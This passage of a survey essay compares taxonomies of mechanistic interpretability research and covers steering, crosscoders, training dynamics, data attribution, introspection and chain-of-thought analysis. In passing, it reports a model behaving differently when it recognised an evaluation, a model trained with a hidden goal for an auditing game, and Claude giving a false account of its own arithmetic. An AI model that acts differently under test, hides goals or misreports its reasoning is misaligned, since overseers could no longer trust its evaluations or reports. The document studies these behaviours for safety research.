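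Circuit analysis also comes under localization in this scheme. Steering comes under decoding, with probes and sparse autoencoders, because all three can rely on the idea that features are directions in activation space. This makes some sense, since a researcher can read a direction with a probe or add it to an activation to steer the model. But the grouping may lead readers to assume that a direction that works well for one purpose also works well for the other, which wasn't true of the linear probes in AxBench.

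Zhang and colleagues combine localization and decoding into the first stage of a pipeline: locate, steer, improve. They list six families of localizing methods and rate how strongly each supports a causal claim:

| Localizing method | What the researcher does | Causal strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude analysis | Ranks components by how large or active they are | Correlational | Low |
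| Vocabulary projection | Reads activations as words, as with the logit lens | Correlational | Low |
| Probing | Trains a classifier on activations | Weak | Medium |
| Gradient detection | Estimates how sensitive the output is to each component | Moderate | Medium |
| Causal attribution | Ablates or patches components | Strong | High |
| Circuit discovery | Finds the important connections | Strong | High |

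The three families of steering methods are changing the strength of activations, adding vectors, and updating a chosen subset of weights. The last stage is to improve the model's alignment, capability or efficiency.

Research by Galichin and co-workers fits the pipeline well. They looked for SAE features that activated often and strongly when a model reached words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". Amplifying features related to reflection made the model write longer answers and reason better. Under the six categories, this study combines discovery and steering.

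Zhang and colleagues list SAE features, along with neurons and attention heads, among the objects a researcher can locate. Their pipeline therefore starts after someone has built a dictionary of features, and has no separate stage for working out what a model represents. Steering doesn't require localization, though the pipeline makes it look as if it does. Zhang and colleagues do consider accurate localization essential for updating chosen weights, but this is hard to reconcile with Hase and colleagues' results on causal tracing.

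### Starting from parts or from concepts

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller et al.) sorts causal research by its unit of analysis, such as neurons, attention heads or directions in activation space. Two explanations of the same behaviour therefore fall into different groups if one uses heads and the other uses features. This is inconvenient for readers interested in the behaviour, but it draws attention to a choice that can affect the result. In the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, for example, the share of successful swaps depended on whether researchers swapped whole activations, SAE features or learned directions.

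Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make the choice of unit the first step of reverse engineering, which has three:

1. Decomposition splits the network into simpler parts.
2. Description proposes what each part does and how the parts interact.
3. Validation tests the proposal. If it fails, the researcher revises the description or the decomposition.

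In concept-based interpretability, by contrast, the researcher starts from a concept, such as past tense, and looks for the part of the network that represents it.

One argument for reverse engineering is that a model may use concepts nobody would think to look for. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small transformer trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. The transformer had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. A probe for carried digits, which people might use to solve such a sum, would have missed this method.

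Their scheme splits discovery in two, placing SAEs under reverse engineering and ordinary probes under concept-based work. It also brings discovery and circuit analysis closer together, because it treats both labelling a feature and explaining an attention head as description. The three steps help readers spot what a study lacks. For example, if nobody has tested a labelled SAE feature on new text or by intervention, the third step is missing.

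Circuit discovery mixes the two approaches. The researcher decomposes the network and describes its parts, but first chooses a task, and that choice depends on a human idea of which prompts belong together. According to Sharkey and colleagues, Miller and co-workers found that a circuit can match the model well on average but poorly on individual prompts. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 on every prompt, while the circuit has a difference of 0 on half of them and 7 on the rest. Both average 3.5, but the circuit doesn't match the model on any prompt.

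Sharkey and colleagues suggest that researchers might learn the division into tasks from the model. Rai, Geva and Yao later strengthened the case for this by finding a single circuit that contained the mechanisms for both addition and questions about boxes. Sharkey and colleagues also warn that circuit discovery looks easier than it is because researchers have deliberately picked tasks that are simple to study.

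### Six research aims

Barez and colleagues distinguish methods from orientations. A method is a procedure that anyone can use, while an orientation is a research programme with its own goals and assumptions. They describe six orientations and rate how well each scales to large models and how well it would hold up if a model were deceptive:

| Orientation | Aim | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
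|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Make models safer without understanding them completely | High | Medium |
| Ambitious | Reach a complete causal understanding | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explain how representations and abilities form during training | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predict how behaviour will develop and intervene during training | Medium | Unknown |
| Introspective | Get models to explain themselves | High | Low |
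| Automated | Replace human analysis with automated pipelines | Medium | Low |

These ratings are based on judgement rather than measurement. Automated interpretability's rating of only medium for scalability is slightly odd, since the main purpose of automation is to analyse more of a model.

Developmental research and research across time both study training. A developmental researcher might ask whether an ability appears suddenly and which stages come before it, while a researcher working across time wants to catch a bad behaviour early enough to stop it from forming. The six categories ignore timing, so research on a circuit belongs in the same category whether it examines a finished model or follows one through training.

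Introspective interpretability partly overlaps with research on CoT unfaithfulness. A model might have access to information about itself that is hard to recover from outside. But its account may be false, as when Claude said it had carried the 1. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to check such accounts by intervening. If a model says it relied on a fact, replacing the internal representation of that fact should change the answer. A self-report also can't establish that something is absent, such as a hidden goal.

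LatentQA is a borderline case of introspection. Barez and colleagues generally don't count it as introspection when a separate model explains the activations, but the explainer in LatentQA is a trained copy of the model it explains.

The orientations overlap by design. Using a simple probe during training as an early warning of bad behaviour, for example, would be both pragmatic and across time. A researcher can also move between orientations without changing methods, such as by tracing one circuit to explain a model as fully as possible, then another only because a product keeps making the same mistake.

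### How much understanding is enough?

Proponents of the pragmatic and ambitious programmes disagree about what researchers should work on. In 2025, Neel Nanda and co-workers set out the pragmatic view, and Leo Gao set out the ambitious one.

As Barez and colleagues describe it, the pragmatic argument starts from the goal of helping advanced AI turn out well. Researchers can contribute to this without understanding a model completely, so they should choose whatever work seems most likely to help. Because future models don't exist yet, researchers should test methods on current models, using proxy tasks that resemble the problems they expect later, and judge the methods by the results. A method doesn't have to involve the model's internals, and prompting is fine if it works best.

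In one of the survey's examples of this approach, researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when there were signs of an evaluation. They used a steering vector to suppress its awareness of being evaluated and test how it would otherwise behave, without needing to explain how it recognised an evaluation. In another example, Marks and co-workers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to find it. The teams used different techniques, which could then be compared.

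Gao's side argues that partial understanding can't guarantee that future systems are safe, because dangerous behaviour might arise in the part that nobody has explained. Researchers should therefore aim to understand a model's algorithms completely enough to predict its behaviour. Gao accepts that current tools fall far short of this, so he proposes measuring progress with loose standards at first and tightening them as the tools improve. One measure is whether someone can predict a feature's activity from its description. Another is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, with no loss of performance.

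Nanda's team at Google DeepMind gave SAE research a lower priority after linear probes did better than SAEs at detecting harmful requests. That decision makes sense on the pragmatic view. The probes' success is a weaker reason for it on the ambitious view, because a probe that detects harmful requests reliably may explain nothing about how the model handles them.

Much of the pragmatic case depends on how closely proxy tasks resemble the real problem. In the audit, the researchers had planted the hidden goal through training, and a technique that found it might miss a goal that arose unintentionally. In the evaluation example, suppressing the model's awareness of being tested doesn't guarantee that it will behave as it would with real users, since the vector may suppress only some of the signs the model uses to recognize a test, or change other things as well.

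The ambitious programme's central argument, that partial understanding can't rule out hidden failures, also applies to the programme itself until it is nearly complete. Its high rating for robustness to deception therefore describes its goal more than what researchers can do now. Even the indirect object identification circuit only partly explains how GPT-2 small chooses between two names, and current models are much larger and have far more behaviour to explain.

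Neither problem is decisive, because pragmatic researchers can make their proxy tasks more realistic, and ambitious ones may produce useful tools long before they can guarantee anything. Research on models designed to be interpretable, such as OpenAI's sparse transformers, combines elements of both approaches by making a practical change to how developers build a model, in the hope of understanding it completely.

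The strongest evidence for the ambitious side would be explanations that stay accurate as models grow and tests get stricter. For the pragmatic side, it would be techniques that find deliberately planted goals and then also find unplanned ones. Until such evidence exists, how to divide money and people between the two depends partly on how soon dangerous systems might arrive, because complete understanding is useful only if it comes in time.

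### One study under eight labels

The indirect object identification study, which explains how GPT-2 small chooses "Mary" over "John", gets a different label in almost every scheme. An asterisk marks a label inferred from the scheme's principle:

| Scheme | What it divides by | Label for the study |
|---|---|---|
| Rai and colleagues | Task | Circuit study |
| Pan and colleagues | Question about reasoning | No clear place* |
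| Ferrando and colleagues | Localizing or decoding | Localization |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stage of a pipeline | Localizing, under three methods |
| *The Quest for the Right Mediator* | Unit of analysis | Attention heads* |
| Sharkey and colleagues | Approach and stage | A pipeline that mixes both approaches |
| Barez and colleagues | Aim | Ambitious* |
| The six categories | Claim | Circuits |

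Zhang and colleagues mention the study by Wang's team under causal attribution because the team ablated heads, under vocabulary projection because they read the heads' outputs as words, and under circuit discovery because they traced connections. All three labels are accurate, but a reader who saw only "causal attribution" wouldn't know that the study explains how the heads work together. Ferrando and colleagues' label "localization" has the same drawback, although they give circuit analysis its own subsection.

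The label "ambitious" describes the attempt to explain a behaviour in full. But Wang's team also used the circuit to predict that mentioning Mary again would cause errors. A researcher who ran the same experiments only to find such weaknesses would be doing pragmatic work.

The study is also hard to place in the six categories. The repeated name's position is an intermediate result that the model uses but doesn't write out, so the definition of implicit reasoning, taken literally, covers this case too. Most people would probably call it matching and copying rather than inference, but the definition sets no minimum complexity for a step.

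### Coverage, overlap and use

Barez and colleagues' orientations cover the widest range of research, including training, self-explanation and work that needs no access to a model's internals, but they also overlap the most. Sorting by unit of analysis usually gives a study one clear label, but readers can learn little from that label about what the researchers found. The split between localizing and decoding is easy to remember, though it separates steps that researchers often combine in one study.

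Rai and colleagues' scheme is probably the most useful for a beginner, because it gives steps to follow for each type of study. An engineer who wants to change a model will get more from Zhang and colleagues, who describe the resources each method requires and how strong its evidence is. Someone deciding which research to fund needs to compare aims, and Barez and colleagues make that easier.

The six categories are most useful to a reader who wants to know what evidence a claim requires. They separate localization from steering, which matters because success at one often doesn't carry over to the other. They also separate out CoT unfaithfulness, which keeps readers from mistaking a probe result for a finding about written reasoning. But the categories overlap, and they cover less than the orientations do.

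The six categories are weakest on discovery, where they group SAEs with probes, although researchers use the two to answer different questions. Sharkey and colleagues are right to separate them. A reader using the six categories can still make this distinction by noting whether the researchers chose the concept before or after examining the activations.

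## Research the six categories leave out

Most interpretability research that seems to fall outside the six categories would fit one of them if that category were defined slightly more broadly. The main exception is research on how mechanisms form during training, which none of the six covers.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by fine-tuning it. Barez and colleagues point out that many worrying behaviours, including sycophancy, arise at this stage. Researchers use model diffing to look for features or circuits that differ between two models, such as the versions before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually takes far less computation than the original training, so they expect the differences to be limited and easier to study than the whole model.

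Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes both models with one dictionary. Each entry has a single activation f for a given text and two directions, b for the base model and c for the chat model. Leaving out the learned offsets:

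base activation ≈ f1·b1 + f2·b2 + …

chat activation ≈ f1·c1 + f2·c2 + …

If an entry's base direction is close to zero, the entry looks like a concept that fine-tuning introduced. But the original training method can produce such entries for concepts that both models have. It penalises each entry by

penalty = f × (length of b + length of c)

Suppose both models represent a concept at strength 1, with directions of length 1. One shared entry incurs a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Two separate entries, one for each model, incur the same total penalty, 1 × (0 + 1) + 1 × (1 + 0) = 2. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and if it produces two separate ones, one of them will look unique to the chat model. The penalty can also shrink a weak base-model direction to zero.

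The crosscoder trained this way had 3,176 entries that looked unique to the chat model. Minder and colleagues tested whether they were by checking how well each entry's chat direction also explained the base model's activations, and most failed. They then trained a second crosscoder that keeps a fixed number of active entries instead of penalising their size. A concept found in both models uses up one of these active entries if the models share an entry for it and two if each has its own, so training favours the shared entry. Most of the entries that looked unique to the chat model in the second crosscoder passed the same check. They included entries for harmful requests, false statements by the user and questions about the model's own feelings.

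To test whether the entries mattered, the researchers added the entries' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Over nine tokens near the start of the answer, adding every entry closed 78% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's. Of the 3,176 entries in the second crosscoder that looked most specific to the chat model, the more specific half closed 50% of the gap and the other half 6%. Over whole answers, all the entries closed only 59%, and the part of the activation that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

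Finding features that one model has and another lacks is a form of discovery, so it doesn't need a new category. The evidence has to include a test that the feature is missing from the other model, which is hard to provide. A crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that the chat model uses in new situations. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning may rotate a feature's direction, which can make an old feature look new.

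Some methods compare models without examining their internals, so they fall outside mechanistic work. Kempf and co-workers had a language model read many pairs of answers and propose differences between the two models that wrote them. According to Barez and colleagues, this matched an SAE-based method on many dimensions and found more abstract differences. A crosscoder study should still show that the crosscoder found something this cheaper method would miss.

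### How mechanisms form during training

Researchers can follow a model through training if its developers saved copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Chang and co-workers (2024) tracked how well models predicted a million tokens of unseen text during five training runs. Some tokens suddenly became easier or harder to predict, at consistent points across the runs. These measurements show when the predictions changed but not which part of the network changed.

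Wang and co-workers (2025) estimated the complexity of each attention head in a two-layer transformer throughout training, based on how much perturbing the head's weights raises the loss. Heads of the same type followed similar curves, and the curves of different types moved apart. The method revealed a previously undescribed circuit for common sequences of tokens that may have other words between them. The researchers didn't have to specify in advance what kind of head they were looking for. However, the measure takes a lot of computation, and Barez and colleagues note that it has worked only on toy models so far.

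Following a circuit across training checkpoints is still circuit research, but it shows why results from one checkpoint may not hold at another. A model may keep an ability while the components that implement it change. For example, some induction heads later become function vector heads.

Explaining why a circuit formed requires a different kind of evidence, which forked-run experiments can provide. Researchers continue training several times from the same checkpoint and change one factor, such as the order of the data. Frankle and co-workers (2020) varied only the random noise in training. Runs that split early could end in quite different solutions, but those that split later tended to end in solutions connected by a straight line through weight space with no rise in loss along it. By then, the noise no longer affected the outcome much.

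None of the six categories requires this evidence. A seventh could cover research into why a model has a particular mechanism. Such research would explain when the mechanism formed and what in the training produced it, and would support the explanation by showing that changing that part of the training prevents or alters the mechanism. Wang and Yue's work on grokking would then belong there as well as under implicit reasoning, because they varied the training data and the weight decay to find out why their network learned to combine facts.

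### Tracing behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much individual training examples contributed to a model's output. One method, TracIn, starts from a single training step. If a step with learning rate η uses one training example, the loss on a test example changes by approximately

change in test loss ≈ −η × (test gradient · training gradient)

Suppose the test gradient is (2, 1) and η is 0.1. A training example with the gradient (1, 3) gives a dot product of 5 and lowers the test loss by about 0.5. One with the gradient (−1, 1) gives a dot product of −1 and raises the loss by about 0.1. TracIn adds up the predicted improvements over several checkpoints, and the examples with the highest totals seem to have helped most.

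Such methods can find influences that a search for matching text would miss. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the prompt asked for a Chinese translation of a passage about playing frisbee with a dog. Another gradient method picked out a document that doesn't mention dogs or frisbees, but alternates English sentences about a singer's career with clumsy Chinese translations.

Barez and colleagues say that training-data attribution fails both of their criteria for mechanistic work, because it traces behaviour to the data without examining the computation in between, and because most methods estimate an effect without testing it. Barez and colleagues still cover it because researchers increasingly use mechanistic analysis to suggest where a behaviour came from and attribution to check that suggestion. Kowal and co-workers extend attribution to concepts inside the model, such as SAE features,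 which they trace to training examples.

Training models on different data gives much stronger evidence but takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and co-workers (2026) trained three models with 6.9 billion parameters, each on 550 billion tokens of differently filtered data, and showed that filtering could keep out knowledge related to biological hazards. This supports a causal claim about the data but doesn't explain what happens inside the model.

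The proposed seventh category could include attribution, because both concern where something in the model came from. Ordinary attribution would be the non-mechanistic part of the category, just as purely behavioural tests are the non-mechanistic part of research on CoT unfaithfulness. Kowal and co-workers' version would be closer to the mechanistic part.

### Models' reports on their own states

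A model's statement that it is thinking about apples may describe its activations or may just be plausible text. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested this by adding a vector for a known concept to the residual stream and asking the model whether it noticed an injected thought and what the thought was about. According to a summary of the paper, the strongest model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials.

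Naming the injected concept is weak evidence of introspection, because a steering vector for apples makes a model more likely to write "apple" even if it isn't introspecting. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) explains that noticing an injection is better evidence, because the vector has no direct connection to the idea of an injection.

Barez and colleagues warn that models may be biased towards confirming whatever hypothesis a question contains, but *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, by Macar, Yang and colleagues, found no false positives across varied prompts and a moderate rate of correct detections. Detection worked best when the model was playing its trained assistant character, which suggests that the ability depends largely on post-training.

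*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open models. The models could correctly report an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify its content. Their wrong answers tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple", and they needed fewer tokens to detect an injection than to identify it correctly.

Training can improve both abilities. Macar and colleagues cite work by Rivera and Africa, who fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of injections and identify 71.2% of concepts that weren't in the training data, again without false positives.

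This research would fit under CoT unfaithfulness if that category were widened to cover the accuracy of anything a model writes about its own processing. The wider category would also include Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59. Injection gives researchers independent knowledge of part of the model's internal state, which most tests of written reasoning lack. But the injected state is artificial, so success doesn't show how accurately models report states that arise naturally.

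### Automated researchers

*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) automates much more of the research process than earlier tools, which mostly labelled features or searched for circuits. Separate AI agents propose a hypothesis, run the experiment, check the result and decide what to revise. The system draws on a graph of 13,000 studies of AI mechanisms and a library of 32 methods. People set the goals and the criteria for success.

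The team had the system reproduce 16 published papers, and both human experts and a language model judged the results. It carried out experiments more reliably than both Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and an earlier automated researcher. Reproducing papers tests how well the system follows a known design, but not whether it can find something new and true.

For one of its own findings, on safety in chemistry laboratories, the system trained a model to give unsafe advice, collected its answers to safety questions and kept only those that another model judged safe. It then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on these answers. Across three training runs, the copy gave unsafe responses to 48.6% of questions with text and images, compared with 20.3% for the original model and 18.3% for copies trained on a normal model's safe answers.

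The comparison with the normal model's answers makes this result fairly convincing, provided the filter removed the unsafe content. But the result is behavioural and doesn't explain the mechanism, so it falls outside the six categories even though it came from a system built for interpretability.

Automation doesn't need a category, because a claim requires the same evidence whether a person or a program makes it. But a single model that labels features may repeat the same mistake across the whole dictionary, while ten researchers would make partly independent mistakes. Barez and colleagues suggest that experts check a random sample of the explanations, for example 5%, without knowing which ones automated checks have flagged or approved. A second language model can help with checking, but it may be prone to the same mistakes as the first.

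### Which sentences in a long chain of thought matter?

Most of the methods in the six categories explain one forward pass, which produces one token. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model that wrote an average of 144 sentences, or 4,208 tokens, to solve a mathematics problem. Thousands of attribution graphs, one for each token, would be very hard to combine into an explanation of such a solution, so the researchers treated each sentence as a unit.

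They picked ten problems that the model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution for each. To measure a sentence's importance, they had the model continue 100 times from just after the sentence and 100 times from just before it. In the second group, they kept only the continuations that began with a sentence of different meaning. They then compared the final answers:

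importance = D(answers without the sentence, answers with it)

Here D is the KL divergence. Suppose 80% of the continuations with the sentence reach the right answer, 20% of those without it do, and all the others give the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.2), or about 0.83.

In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first calculates 20, from five digits of four bits each, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and has only three bits. In sentence 13, the model switches to converting the number to decimal, and from there it usually reaches the right answer, 19. When the researchers stopped it at sentence 13 and made it answer, it was never correct, because it hadn't done the conversion yet.

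Lanham and colleagues' test, which cuts the reasoning off and asks for an answer, would therefore miss the importance of sentence 13. Across the 20 solutions, asking for an early answer made calculations look most important, while resampling gave more weight to sentences that make a plan, express doubt or reconsider earlier steps. A necessary calculation may still get a low resampling score if the model would have done it anyway once it had the plan.

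The researchers also found attention heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Ablating these heads reduced accuracy more than ablating random ones. In another test, they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured how the predictions for later sentences changed. The results correlated with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Part of the difference is expected, because blocking attention measures only a sentence's direct effect, while resampling also includes effects that pass through other sentences. Blocking attention also puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

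The importance scores are a localization result if a sentence can count as a location. A map of which sentences affect which others resembles a circuit, and Bogdan and colleagues tentatively use that word. Neither result explains how the model's internal computation carries the effect of one sentence to another. To explain that, a researcher could start with the attention heads that attend to sentence 13 and trace how the plan changes the model's activations when the model begins the conversion. A complete account would need to cover both the sentences and the activations, which none of the six categories requires.

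### Following one behaviour all the way

Few studies take a single behaviour from feature discovery through a circuit to a tested intervention. Marks and colleagues came close when they removed a gender cue from a classifier, although the removal didn't depend on the circuit. Mechanist's study of beliefs covers a different set of steps.

Language models sometimes confuse facts they have learned with what somebody in the prompt believes. For example, a model may have learned that the 2026 World Cup final takes place in New Jersey. If the prompt says that James believes it is in Los Angeles, the model may answer "Los Angeles" when asked where the final is, or "New Jersey" when asked where James believes it is.

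In Pythia-1B, a small open model, the system ranked attention heads by their importance for each question and set the top ones to zero. Removing one head in layer 4 cut accuracy on James's belief from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the real location was 0.71. Removing a group of heads in later layers cut accuracy on the real location from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on James's belief to 1.00. A model that always repeated James's belief would score 0 on the real location and 1 on the belief, so the later heads seem to stop the stated belief from overriding the real location in the model's answers. Removing the layer 4 head hardly changed general language prediction, so the damage was fairly specific.

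Wang and colleagues also tracked the heads through training, at checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 143,000. The ability to report James's belief appeared before the ability to ignore it, and as each ability developed, removing its heads had a larger effect. The system also trained a probe to recognise which kind of question the model was answering and strengthened the matching heads. The team reports that this made the answers more accurate and consistent.

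This study connects a behaviour, a location, its development and an intervention. The ablations don't show what information the heads read or how later components use it, so the study doesn't identify a circuit.

### What counts of papers can and can't show

Arb Research publishes an annual review of technical AI safety. For the 2025 edition, its researchers processed every alignment preprint, all posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and spent about two hours on each entry. The page *White-box safety (i.e. Interpretability)* gives the number of papers for each type of work. The last column below shows where each type would mostly go in the six categories:

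| Type of work | Papers | Closest category |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse coding, including SAEs | 44 | Discovery |
| Reverse engineering | 33 | Circuits |
| Other interpretability | 19 | Varies |
| Activation engineering | 15 | Steering |
| Learning dynamics | 14 | None |
| Structure and geometry of representations | 13 | Discovery |
| Data attribution | 12 | None |
| Lie and deception detectors | 11 | Discovery, if they use activations |
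| Monitoring concepts | 11 | Discovery or steering |
| Extracting latent knowledge | 9 | Discovery |
| Model diffing | 9 | Discovery, with two models |
| Human inductive biases | 6 | None |
| Causal abstractions | 3 | Localization or circuits |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 3 | Varies |

The counts add up to 202. Sparse coding accounts for 22% of the total, and learning dynamics and data attribution together account for 13%. The proposed seventh category would therefore cover a modest share of this list.

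These numbers depend a good deal on where the category boundaries are drawn. The section "isn't very conceptually clean", according to the page. Only three papers appear under causal abstractions, but a study that tests a model against a known algorithm could also count as reverse engineering. The same review also discusses steering under black-box safety, so 15 isn't its total for steering. Arb Research says the review mostly captures work on problems that already lend themselves to papers. The review uses only public information, so it leaves out unpublished research at AI companies.

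Zhang and colleagues tagged a similar number of papers, over 200, but chose them as examples for their pipeline of locating, steering and improving. Counting these tags could therefore show which methods researchers combine in applied work, but not whether localization and steering dominate the field. The scheme also has no natural tag for research on how mechanisms form during training, however much of it exists.

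Neither list measures effort or progress. A paper that took two people a month counts as much as one that took a large team a year. There might be 44 papers on sparse coding because the problem is important, because it is difficult, or because good public tools exist. The lists also can't show how many studies follow a behaviour from discovery to intervention, since they sort papers by topic or method. To find out, someone would have to read a random sample of papers and record which claims each one makes and whether it tests them.
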